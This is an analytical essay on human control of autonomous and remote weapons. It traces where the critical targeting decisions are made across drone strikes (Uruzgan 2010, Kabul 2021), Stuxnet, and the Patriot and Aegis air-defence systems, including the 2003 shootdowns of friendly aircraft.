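# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of autonomous weapons, and where the critical decisions are made

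## What the terms mean and what Singer and Wright observed

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun dating from 1980 that defends U.S. Navy ships against missiles. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. Systems of that generation mostly shot at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets designers build weapons that can attack a wider range of targets in busier surroundings.

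People who debate autonomous weapons usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and firing. A person may be in the loop, on it or out of it. Singer and Wright (2013), in *An Obama Doctrine on New Rules of War*, wrote instead about where and when people make the decision that matters.

### The targeting process, with one truck

Suppose a surveillance aircraft picks up a truck on a desert road. The steps from there to an explosion, and a little past it, make up the targeting process. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before a 2026 revision, has six of them, known colloquially as the "kill chain":

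1. Find. A sensor detects the truck. Commanders have already set out what the sensors should look for and where, and the truck meets enough of those criteria for staff to nominate it for a closer look.
2. Fix. Staff point more sensors at the truck to establish what it is (a missile launcher under canvas, or a lorry full of melons) and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach.
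3. Track. The sensors keep the truck in continuous view. If it disappears under a bridge and they lose it, staff may have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find.
4. Target. Staff pick a weapon, estimate the damage to whatever is nearby, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and obtain approval. This is often the slowest step.
5. Engage. Someone confirms that the truck is hostile and orders the attack, and the order goes to the operator of the weapon.
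6. Assess. Sensors look at what is left, and staff judge whether to strike again.

Three rules of the law of war apply to these steps. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

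Who gives the approval in the fourth step varies widely. The U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the best information to have this authority, but for some sensitive targets it belongs to someone above the joint force commander. If an armed drone's own camera spots the truck, the drone can combine the find and fix steps, and its crew may then complete the target and engage steps without lengthy coordination. The number of people who review the same truck might therefore range from a handful to a building full of specialists.

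The timing varies too. The truck on the road is a case of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that nobody had planned for that day and may have to finish within minutes. If analysts had known for a week that the truck was a launcher parked in a certain depot, it would have gone through deliberate targeting instead, which normally works 72 to 96 hours ahead. Planners then put the depot on a daily order, the joint force commander approves the missions, and the authority to attack passes down to the crews who fly them. (The Air Force has since reworked some of this: according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the revision took in recent changes to dynamic targeting and added requirements on civilian harm.)

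NATO's version of the deliberate process, as Sari describes it, is a series of filters. Political leaders decide which sets of targets may be considered. Intelligence staff develop candidates, reviewers check that each one is a lawful target, and commanders rank those that pass. Just before the attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari concludes that target selection is a gradual narrowing with no single point of decision. That seems right as a description of the paperwork, but some choices affect the outcome much more than others. The critical decision is the last human choice that actually determines what is attacked. For the parked launcher, that was probably the commander's approval days earlier, even though a pilot pressed the button. But if the pilot looked properly and would have turned back on seeing melons, the critical decision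 was the pilot's.

### In, on and out of the loop

The standard definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons into three groups by how much humans are involved in their actions.

A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. It may find, follow and aim at a truck, for example, but it cannot fire unless someone looks at the image and approves the shot.

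A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator supervises it and can override it. Here the software classifies the truck as a launcher and the weapon attacks unless the supervisor stops it, whereas a human-in-the-loop weapon would not attack without the operator's approval. Preventing a mistaken attack therefore depends heavily on the intervention time, which is the time a supervisor has to notice an error, judge it and stop the weapon.

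With a human-out-of-the-loop weapon, nobody can intervene after activation. People can contribute only before launch, by setting the area, the duration and the description of what counts as a launcher. Wood (2026), who works on the ethics of autonomous systems at Hamburg University of Technology, calls these "off-the-loop" systems.

These terms do not measure how sophisticated the machine is. A contributor to Just Security, an online forum on security law, pointed out that a land mine and a toaster both have people out of the loop once they are switched on, and both use a very simple mechanical switch. They differ in the task they perform. Because the task matters, CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, recommended asking separately for each task whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it with nobody able to intervene. A self-driving car changes lanes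 by itself while its passenger still chooses the destination. Similarly, a drone can fly its own route, find the truck and track it, and remain a human-in-the-loop weapon because a person approves the shot.

The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch itself counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considers the supervision so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The label therefore depends on what the supervisor can do in practice, which can't be determined from the weapon's design alone. Wood disagrees with Human Rights Watch about whether off-the-loop weapons are acceptable, but he makes a similar point about people in the loop, noting that an operator can press the release button without understanding either the situation or the machine. The Pentagon has its own names for the categories,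 and its term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human supervisor, as Human Rights Watch (2013) observed in a review of Pentagon policy. Most current definitions also include such weapons.

### What "select" can mean

All three definitions depend on the word "select", which is ambiguous. In the truck example, a person can choose this particular truck, the one with the torn canvas now passing the well, or a kind of truck, such as any launcher of a certain model found in this valley in the next two hours. A person can also choose only an area and let the weapon attack any vehicle that moves there tonight.

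If a person chose a specific truck before launch, the weapon only has to reach it, though software may steer the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). If the person instead described a kind of truck, the weapon searches for something that fits the description, which raises the question of who selected the truck that gets hit.

Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, argued that when a weapon scans a space for a radar signature or a face, a person has already selected the target by programming the parameters or identifying the object or the area. She called such weapons automatic and kept "autonomous" for weapons that can learn and change their sub-goals while deployed. She still thought automatic weapons could wreak havoc among civilians, and she wanted states to regulate them and to ban weapons that learn outright.

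Sari draws the line elsewhere, using the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it detects something to attack). Its operators launch it into a defined area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Sari counts this as target selection by the weapon, because it goes through individual candidates and singles one out. He adds that the selection is never wholly automatic, because people chose the category of target.

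Sari's account is more useful for locating the critical decision. On Roff's reading, a person "selected" a truck that no person ever looked at. Whoever wrote the description decided that trucks of that kind would be attacked, without knowing whether this one carried missiles or furniture. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, treats this gap as central: those who decide on the attack do not specify exactly when and where force will land, and sensors and pre-encoded target profiles carry out the decision later.

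The loose reading would also let the Harpy's user claim to be in the loop, because choosing the category "hostile radars" would count as selecting a target. A person is in the loop in any useful sense only after picking or approving the particular truck. Diplomats are still working on the wording. A June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Sari, excludes systems for which the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This leaves a narrower version of the same ambiguity, because it is unclear whether all the launchers in a valley would count as a "group".

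### The memorandum of January 2013

Peter W. Singer and Thomas Wright addressed their memorandum to President Obama on 17 January 2013, days before his second term began. It was part of a briefing book from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. They wrote that a new generation of technology "moves the point of critical human decision" both "geographically off the battlefield" and, increasingly, "chronologically away from the time of kinetic action", meaning the moment when something gets hit.

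Singer and Wright gave two examples, unmanned aircraft and malware that can do physical damage. By their count, the United States had more than 8,000 unmanned aerial systems and 12,000 unmanned ground systems, and had carried out over 400 drone strikes in places like Pakistan and Yemen. The malware was Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. They called it the first known use of a specially designed cyber weapon. They expected later systems to be more autonomous.

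The sentence about geography and chronology is background to Singer and Wright's request that the president set out a public doctrine on how the United States would develop, deploy and use such weapons, ending in a major speech. Their model was the early nuclear age, when the Truman and Eisenhower administrations reviewed the new weapon at length and stated doctrine in public. The new doctrine would address, among other things, whether to ban some technologies in advance, whether existing law was sufficient, how military use differed from use by intelligence agencies, and when Congress had to authorise a deployment. They also asked how to keep Americans from becoming numb to the political consequences of using weapons that spare the operator physical risk.

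Singer and Wright considered the objections to a public American doctrine. It might alert rivals or limit what the United States could do, and other countries might not follow it. They replied that if the United States said nothing, others would speak in its place. By their count, 76 other countries had military robotics programmes at the end of 2012, and states that used the weapons more crudely could claim to be following an American precedent.

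The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not appear in the memorandum. Singer and Wright observed a shift but did not classify weapons by it, define "critical", or measure how far or how early the decision had moved. As evidence, the passage is an informed generalisation from two examples.

Singer distrusted the loop vocabulary. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) argued that people began leaving the loop long before there were robots on the battlefield. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight already handled calculations too complex for a person and determined when a B-17 dropped its bombs. This example supports his argument only weakly, because the bombsight set the moment of release but people had chosen the target. His other examples are stronger. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Singer wrote that the human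 power in the loop in these cases was "actually only veto power", and that the crews were unwilling to use even that against the computer's judgement. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

Singer also saw practical pressures that would weaken the human role further. Armies save personnel only if one operator can supervise several machines, yet he reported research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they handled two drones instead of one. A robot that needs a human's permission by radio also stops being useful once the enemy jams the radio.

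In a later talk, *War Technology Shifts*, Singer explained that the shift in place came first. The strike happens in Pakistan, while the person flying the aircraft may be in Nevada, 7,000 miles away. The shift in time was one of the next steps. People still make decisions, but they make them before sending the weapon out, and it then operates without them. He remarked that this is called autonomy in robotics.

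### Why place, time and the loop come apart

Autonomy does tend to push the human choice earlier, so Singer had reason to connect the two. But a person's position relative to the loop does not determine how far they are from the attack in space or time. The crew in Nevada is fully in the loop from another continent, because it can watch the truck on live video and approve the shot seconds before it. A soldier beside a launcher whose weapons attack anything matching a target library is close enough to hear the launch and may even have a stop button, but the engineer who compiled the library chose what to attack months ago.

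A weapon can also be in the loop when the human decision was made long before the attack. If a commander approved the depot's coordinates three days ago, a missile aimed there attacks a target that a person specifically selected. In those three days, the launcher may have left and a family may have parked there.

Wood gives an example of what an early decision can miss. He sets his office thermostat in the morning and cannot change it later. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms comes to visit, and the thermostat lowers the temperature because Wood is wearing a thick sweater. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under his control and that he is at fault for not thinking ahead. Even if he is right, the outcome depended on what he had in mind in the morning.

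Five questions, then, are worth asking of any weapon or incident:

- Who made the critical decision? For the truck it could be a drone crew, a commander, or the engineer who wrote the description of a launcher.
- Where was that person? Someone in the next valley and someone in Nevada may be looking at the same video, or only one of them may have seen the road.
- How long before impact did they decide? The answer can be seconds, the three or four days of a planned strike, or the months since somebody last updated a target library.
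- On what information? "A truck" on a grainy screen, a week of surveillance and a line in a database are very different grounds for the same explosion.
- Could anyone still have stopped the attack? A stop button counts for little if the supervisor has half a second to use it, or has no independent way of telling that the truck is full of melons.

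## Remotely piloted drones and Stuxnet: decisions made far away and in advance

Singer and Wright had two weapons in mind in 2013, armed drones and Stuxnet, and people play very different roles in their use. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are aircraft with cameras and missiles but no one on board. A crew flies them by satellite, and a person approves each shot. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and nobody approved its actions once it had found its target.

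### Who takes part in a drone strike

A Predator crew has three members. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its missiles, the sensor operator points the camera and the laser that guides them, and a mission intelligence coordinator handles messages to and from everyone else. The crew in the first case below sat at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas.

The satellite link delays the crew's response to what the camera records by roughly a second or two, so a separate crew near the runway usually handles take-off and landing. The delay matters less for decisions that take minutes or hours, where the bigger problem is what the picture leaves out. At night the crew sees warm shapes in infrared, perhaps from 14,000 feet, and if they zoom in on one truck they lose sight of the others.

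Analysts known as screeners watch the same video as the crew and type what they see into a chat room that the crew reads. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the lead screener on the Uruzgan strike was a civilian contractor in Florida, which surprised the general who investigated the strike. Military lawyers sit in the air operations centre in Qatar and in headquarters nearer the fighting, but they advise only if someone calls them. When a drone supports troops, the decision to strike usually belongs to the commander on the ground, who speaks to the crew through an air controller beside him.

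### Tactical generals

Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, argued that the video link moves decisions up the ranks as well as away from the field. He opens with a four-star general who spent two hours watching a Predator feed of a compound. The general saw armed men come and go, ordered a strike, and chose the size of the bomb. Junior officers normally do that job, and Singer asked who was doing the general's job in the meantime.

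Singer granted that the general had a case, since a commander knows his own intentions best and will answer for the strike if it goes wrong. But he thought that senior officers overestimate how much they can learn from video. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live pictures of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan placed Americans there. Several commanders can also watch at once. Singer described drones that took off from a base in the Persian Gulf and flew over Iraq while their pilots sat in Nevada. A commander at each of the three places thought he was in charge.

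Singer quoted a retired marine who expected a president to soon ask why he needed twenty links in the chain of command. Sanger, in *Cyber, Drones, and Secrecy*, reports that by 2012 President Obama was personally overseeing the list of people drones might target. The general was judging a scene as it unfolded, whereas putting a name on a list settles who may be attacked well before anyone sees that person on camera.

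### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

This strike is unusually well documented. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official transcript of the crew's conversations and radio calls, and the investigators' file is about 2,000 pages long.

At about 3 a.m., helicopters landed a twelve-man U.S. Special Forces team and some fifty Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb workshop. They were not allowed to search until daylight. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction from the file, they waited in the dark and picked up Taliban radio messages calling for an attack. At 4:54 the crew of their supporting gunship found three vehicles five or six kilometres away, heading south towards the village. The air controller replied at once that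 the vehicles were "bad", and within ten minutes he thought the rules of engagement would allow a strike. The gunship's commander could see only hot spots, so he asked the Predator crew to take a look.

Over the next three and a half hours the Predator crew watched people on a bad road, fording a river, mending punctures and stopping to pray. They inferred an attacking force. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the inference almost minute by minute:

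- 5:34. The pilot and sensor operator think they see a rifle. A little earlier they had noticed cold patches on the passengers' chests and taken them for hidden weapons.
- 5:36 to 5:38. The Florida screeners report one child near the vehicles, then two. The sensor operator doubts it, and the pilot tells the air controller that there are two "possible" children.
- 5:41. After what looks like a scuffle, the pilot reports the potential use of human shields.
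- 6:17. The passengers get out for the dawn prayer, and the crew treats this as a sign that they are Taliban.
- About 6:50. Two fighter jets pass overhead and the vehicles turn west, away from Khod.
- 7:10. The screeners write that the vehicles seem to be leaving, and soon afterwards that they are too far from the troops to be flanking them. The crew does not pass this on.
- After 7:30. The crew and the screeners settle on one adolescent, and the air controller answers that a twelve-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous.

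After the convoy turned west, its passengers could have done little to look innocent. Driving away from the team now counted as a flanking manoeuvre, although driving towards it had counted as an attack. When investigators asked the air controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he said it could have travelled north.

Two headquarters were also watching the video. In Kandahar, a military lawyer arrived shortly after 8:00 and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured 12.8 km. The lawyer advised that he saw no hostile act or intent and that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike, and the staff agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. At Bagram, one level up, a colonel acted like the tactical generals Singer describes. He had walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" He telephoned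 Kandahar to press for a strike because he believed that the vehicles were closing in on Khod, but an icon on the screen in front of him showed them heading southwest. He later admitted that he had missed it.

The ground force commander, a captain at Khod, made the decision without knowing about these discussions. He could not see the vehicles and relied on what the Predator crew reported over the radio. New radio intercepts had convinced him that the Taliban were surrounding his troops. He had the authority to order the strike himself and did so. He later said that he had told Kandahar before the strike, but investigators could find no transcripts of his reports after 6:50. An officer in Kandahar said that they would have stopped him had they known.

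Two Kiowa helicopters attacked at 8:46. Their crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together for safety. Holder (2021) writes in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that they had no weapons. Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators identified 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

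Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to give the captain the analysis he needed. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, although he thought the strike went against the intent of a directive meant to reduce civilian deaths.

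Holder thinks the legal finding is part of the problem. The rules required a threat, so the crew looked for things that would establish one (weapons, men of fighting age, "tactical" movement), and nobody asked whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers. He concedes that one case cannot show how common this is, but the transcript supports his reading of this one. The crew came closest to doubt at 7:19, when the coordinator wondered whether the men had been "spooked" and had called off their attack, though he still assumed they were insurgents.

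The captain's order was the critical decision. He gave it in Afghanistan shortly before the helicopters fired, about 15 km from the vehicles according to the investigators, or 21 km according to Holder. The people watching the convoy were in Nevada and Florida, and his decision depended on what they chose to pass on. The case complicates the usual picture of remote warfare because it was mainly surveillance that had moved off the battlefield.

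### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The second strike came during the American evacuation of Kabul, three days after ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, bombed the airport and killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that in the 36 hours before the strike his staff had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them contradictory. The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul.

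As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up, and a man at the compound handed its occupants a bag. The Reapers followed the car for the rest of the day. At 9:35 it reached another compound, which held the office of an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. Men unloaded bags and jugs there at 11:19, at about the time of a new intelligence report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon men loaded the boot with items the watchers took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the driver backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man the watchers took for an accomplice walked up. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

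The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, up to seven of them children. The staff had counted two adults and believed no civilians were nearby. Afterwards they saw a large fireball and reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. McKenzie's investigators thought a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

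Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the team running the surveillance, known as a strike cell, in Qatar. General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at Kabul airport, approved the strike. Once again, a commander close by relied on surveillance run from far away. This time a general made the decision, as Singer had predicted, but his rank did not prevent the error.

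Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated independently and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). (Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.) He thought the mistake was linking the intelligence to that particular house and car, and he did not question the intelligence itself. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

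McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", since the cell had watched the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing he said that they had not had time to study the pattern of life around it. Both statements can be true. Eight hours is long for dynamic targeting, but the cell spent them following a car it already suspected, and each stop added to its suspicion. Two minutes was long enough to see a child and call off the launch only if someone was looking for children.

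Many people were in the loop for hours during both strikes, so human approval is not enough to prevent such errors. That doesn't show that approval is useless. We can't tell from two disasters how often a crew looked at a truck, saw farmers and left it alone, because those cases don't lead to long investigations. At Uruzgan several people did get something right: the screeners reported children, the lawyer advised against a strike, and the Kiowa crews stopped firing. Of these, only the helicopter crews could stop the attack themselves, and they saw the clothing too late to save most of the victims.

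### How Stuxnet recognised its target

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Small industrial computers called controllers run the machinery, and Stuxnet's purpose was to make the controllers damage the centrifuges without the staff noticing. Engineers at the security company Symantec, among others, took the worm apart after its discovery in 2010 and worked out how it identified the right machines:

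1. The worm spread between Windows computers through memory sticks and local networks. On each one it looked for Step 7, the software with which engineers program Siemens controllers. If Step 7 was missing, the worm could copy itself onward but had nothing to sabotage.
2. If it found Step 7, it checked the model of any controller that the computer was used to program. The main attack code was for the Siemens S7-315. A second set, for the larger S7-417, was inactive in the versions that spread widely.
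3. It then read the controller's configuration. It required at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.
4. Finally it monitored the converters for about two weeks to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that suits centrifuges and very little else.

When everything matched, the code raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, which strained the rotors, and then returned it to normal. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz for fifty minutes, which slowed the motors almost to a standstill, before bringing them back up to speed. Meanwhile it replayed readings recorded during normal operation to the plant's monitoring software. The operators in the control room therefore saw old readings instead of current ones, and would have had no reason to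 press a stop button.

The worm also infected many computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Singer put the number at 25,000, while Symantec counted about 100,000 by late September 2010, most of them in Iran. Their owners had to remove the worm, but almost none of them had a controller that could pass its checks, so their machinery kept running as before. Singer suggested that Stuxnet might be the first ethical weapon because it could harm only its intended target, and he said that even centrifuges in someone's basement would have been safe.

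Stuxnet checked for a specific set of equipment, but its checks could not establish that the equipment was at Natanz, or even in Iran. A second plant with the same controllers and converters, running at the same speeds, would have passed. Stuxnet's designers had described a kind of target, as the makers of a radar-hunting munition do, but in such detail that probably only one place in the world matched.

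### Design, approval and release

The engineers who wrote the checks decided what Stuxnet would attack, so by the definition used here they made all or most of the critical decision. To make it, they needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment before Stuxnet was released.

Presidents decided whether the operation would go ahead. Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter, traces it to U.S. Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, working with an Israeli intelligence unit, and says that the American government has never officially acknowledged it. George W. Bush urged Obama to keep the programme when they met in January 2009. Obama then reviewed it repeatedly in the White House Situation Room, with a giant schematic of the Natanz plant in front of him. He approved an attack on a specific plant rather than a category of target, but he could not know what any given centrifuge would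 be doing on the day, or who might be standing next to it.

The operators gave up most of their remaining control when they released the worm. An infected computer with an internet connection could contact the operators' servers and receive new instructions. The controllers at Natanz were on a network without such a connection, so an update could reach them only indirectly, for instance if someone carried in a newer copy on a memory stick. The designers had also programmed the worm to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. No one could recall the copies that had already spread, or keep other people from studying them.

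The people involved seem to have understood this. Sanger writes that the possibility of code escaping and harming civilians almost paralysed American cyber operators. He finds it odd that governments have hesitated more over cyber weapons, which mostly break equipment, than over drones, which kill people. This may be partly because a drone crew can call off a strike until the last moment, whereas the people who deploy a worm have to get everything right in advance because their control ends when they release it.

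Drone strikes divided the work among people on different continents, but the decision was still made shortly before the attack. In both strikes the approving officer was also fairly close to the target, though he depended on people who were far away. With Stuxnet, the decision was made in offices in Washington and Israel, months or more before the damage. At Uruzgan a helicopter crew could still see coloured cloth and stop shooting, but if Stuxnet's designers had described their target incorrectly, the code would have broken machines somewhere else while the screens there showed that everything was normal.

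## Patriot and Aegis air defence: supervising a system with seconds to intervene

Unlike Stuxnet's makers, who could not recall it after release, an air-defence crew can in principle stop its weapon until the last moment. Armed forces have relied on this arrangement for decades. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in January 1984. Aegis, which links a powerful radar, computers and missiles aboard American cruisers and destroyers, is about as old. Crews can set either system to require a person's approval for each launch or to fire on its own while a person supervises.

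### Why air defence came first

Defenders may have less than a minute's warning of a missile, and attackers often fire several at once. Missile defence is also easier to automate than a search for one truck among many. Radar measures an object's speed, height and heading, which is often enough to tell a missile from a passenger jet. A correct interception normally kills no one because a missile has no crew.

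Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. That short-lived American system of the 1970s had a very different job, defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's crew gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. No airliners flew at that height, and commanders would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war.

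Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to approve each step. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no disaster followed, and he thinks the Army came home too confident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but he says it had no effect.

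### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. An engagement goes roughly like this:

1. Detect. The radar picks up an object, and the computer combines successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is going.
2. Classify. Software compares the track with stored descriptions of threats. A fast descent straight towards the battery, for instance, may suggest an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. This is identification friend or foe, or IFF. Silence counts towards a hostile classification, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is silent too.
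3. Rank. Software puts the threats in order, largely by how soon each will reach something the battery is protecting.
4. Engage. A launcher fires an interceptor. The operator can still abort it in flight.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the operator is on the loop. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement, other than by stopping it.

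Aegis follows a similar sequence but has more settings. The crew writes rules, called doctrine statements, in advance for how the system should treat tracks with a certain speed, height or heading. In most settings, someone must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that fits the rules unless the crew intervenes.

### How much time a supervisor has

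In a hypothetical example, a radar detects a missile 80 km away, flying straight at the radar at 1.5 km per second, so it will arrive in about 53 seconds (80 ÷ 1.5). The system needs 10 seconds to form and classify the track, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target. That leaves 28 seconds for a person to check the classification and decide. If three missiles appear together and one operator deals with them in turn, the operator has about 9 seconds for each.

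| Detected at | Arrives after | Left to decide, one track | Left for each of three tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 27 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| 80 km | 53 s | 28 s | 9 s |
| 160 km | 107 s | 82 s | 27 s |

Doubling the range from 80 to 160 km nearly triples the time to decide, because classification and flight still take 25 seconds. Halving the range to 40 km leaves almost no time. A sea-skimming missile that appears over the horizon late can therefore leave no time for a human check, however good the operator is.

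The mode determines what happens if the operator hesitates. In semi-automatic mode, the missile gets through if the operator hasn't decided to fire within 28 seconds. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator may have less than 28 seconds to do so, because the system can fire as soon as it has classified the track. The operator would then have to react at once or abort the interceptor during its 15 seconds in flight.

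### Patriot in Iraq, March and April 2003

The coalition took about 60 Patriot fire units to the invasion of Iraq. They were there to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, stopping eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

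During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very good classifier is dangerous. If the software had recognised every missile and misjudged only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have raised nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

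#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings are summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

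The board did not blame the crew for breaking any rule, because they had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. Their screen was wrong for several reasons that had arisen before the Tornado came into view:

- Whoever programmed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles had based them on the many types available worldwide. They were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The board thought they should have covered only what Iraq was known to have.
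- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.
- A second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but the battery had not loaded that code.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

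The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the crew had a real choice in that minute, but their training pushed them towards firing, and the display gave them little reason not to.

#### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. That step became the human approval to fire, but it failed as a safeguard in April.

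In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was responsible for several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker found no missile and locked on to a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

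The tactical director's words led to a missile launch that he had not decided on, and nobody chose the F/A-18 as the target. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this criticism hindsight because he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. The pilot, who selected the target directly, had taken the battery for an enemy one, much the same mistake as the Patriot software had made.

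#### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

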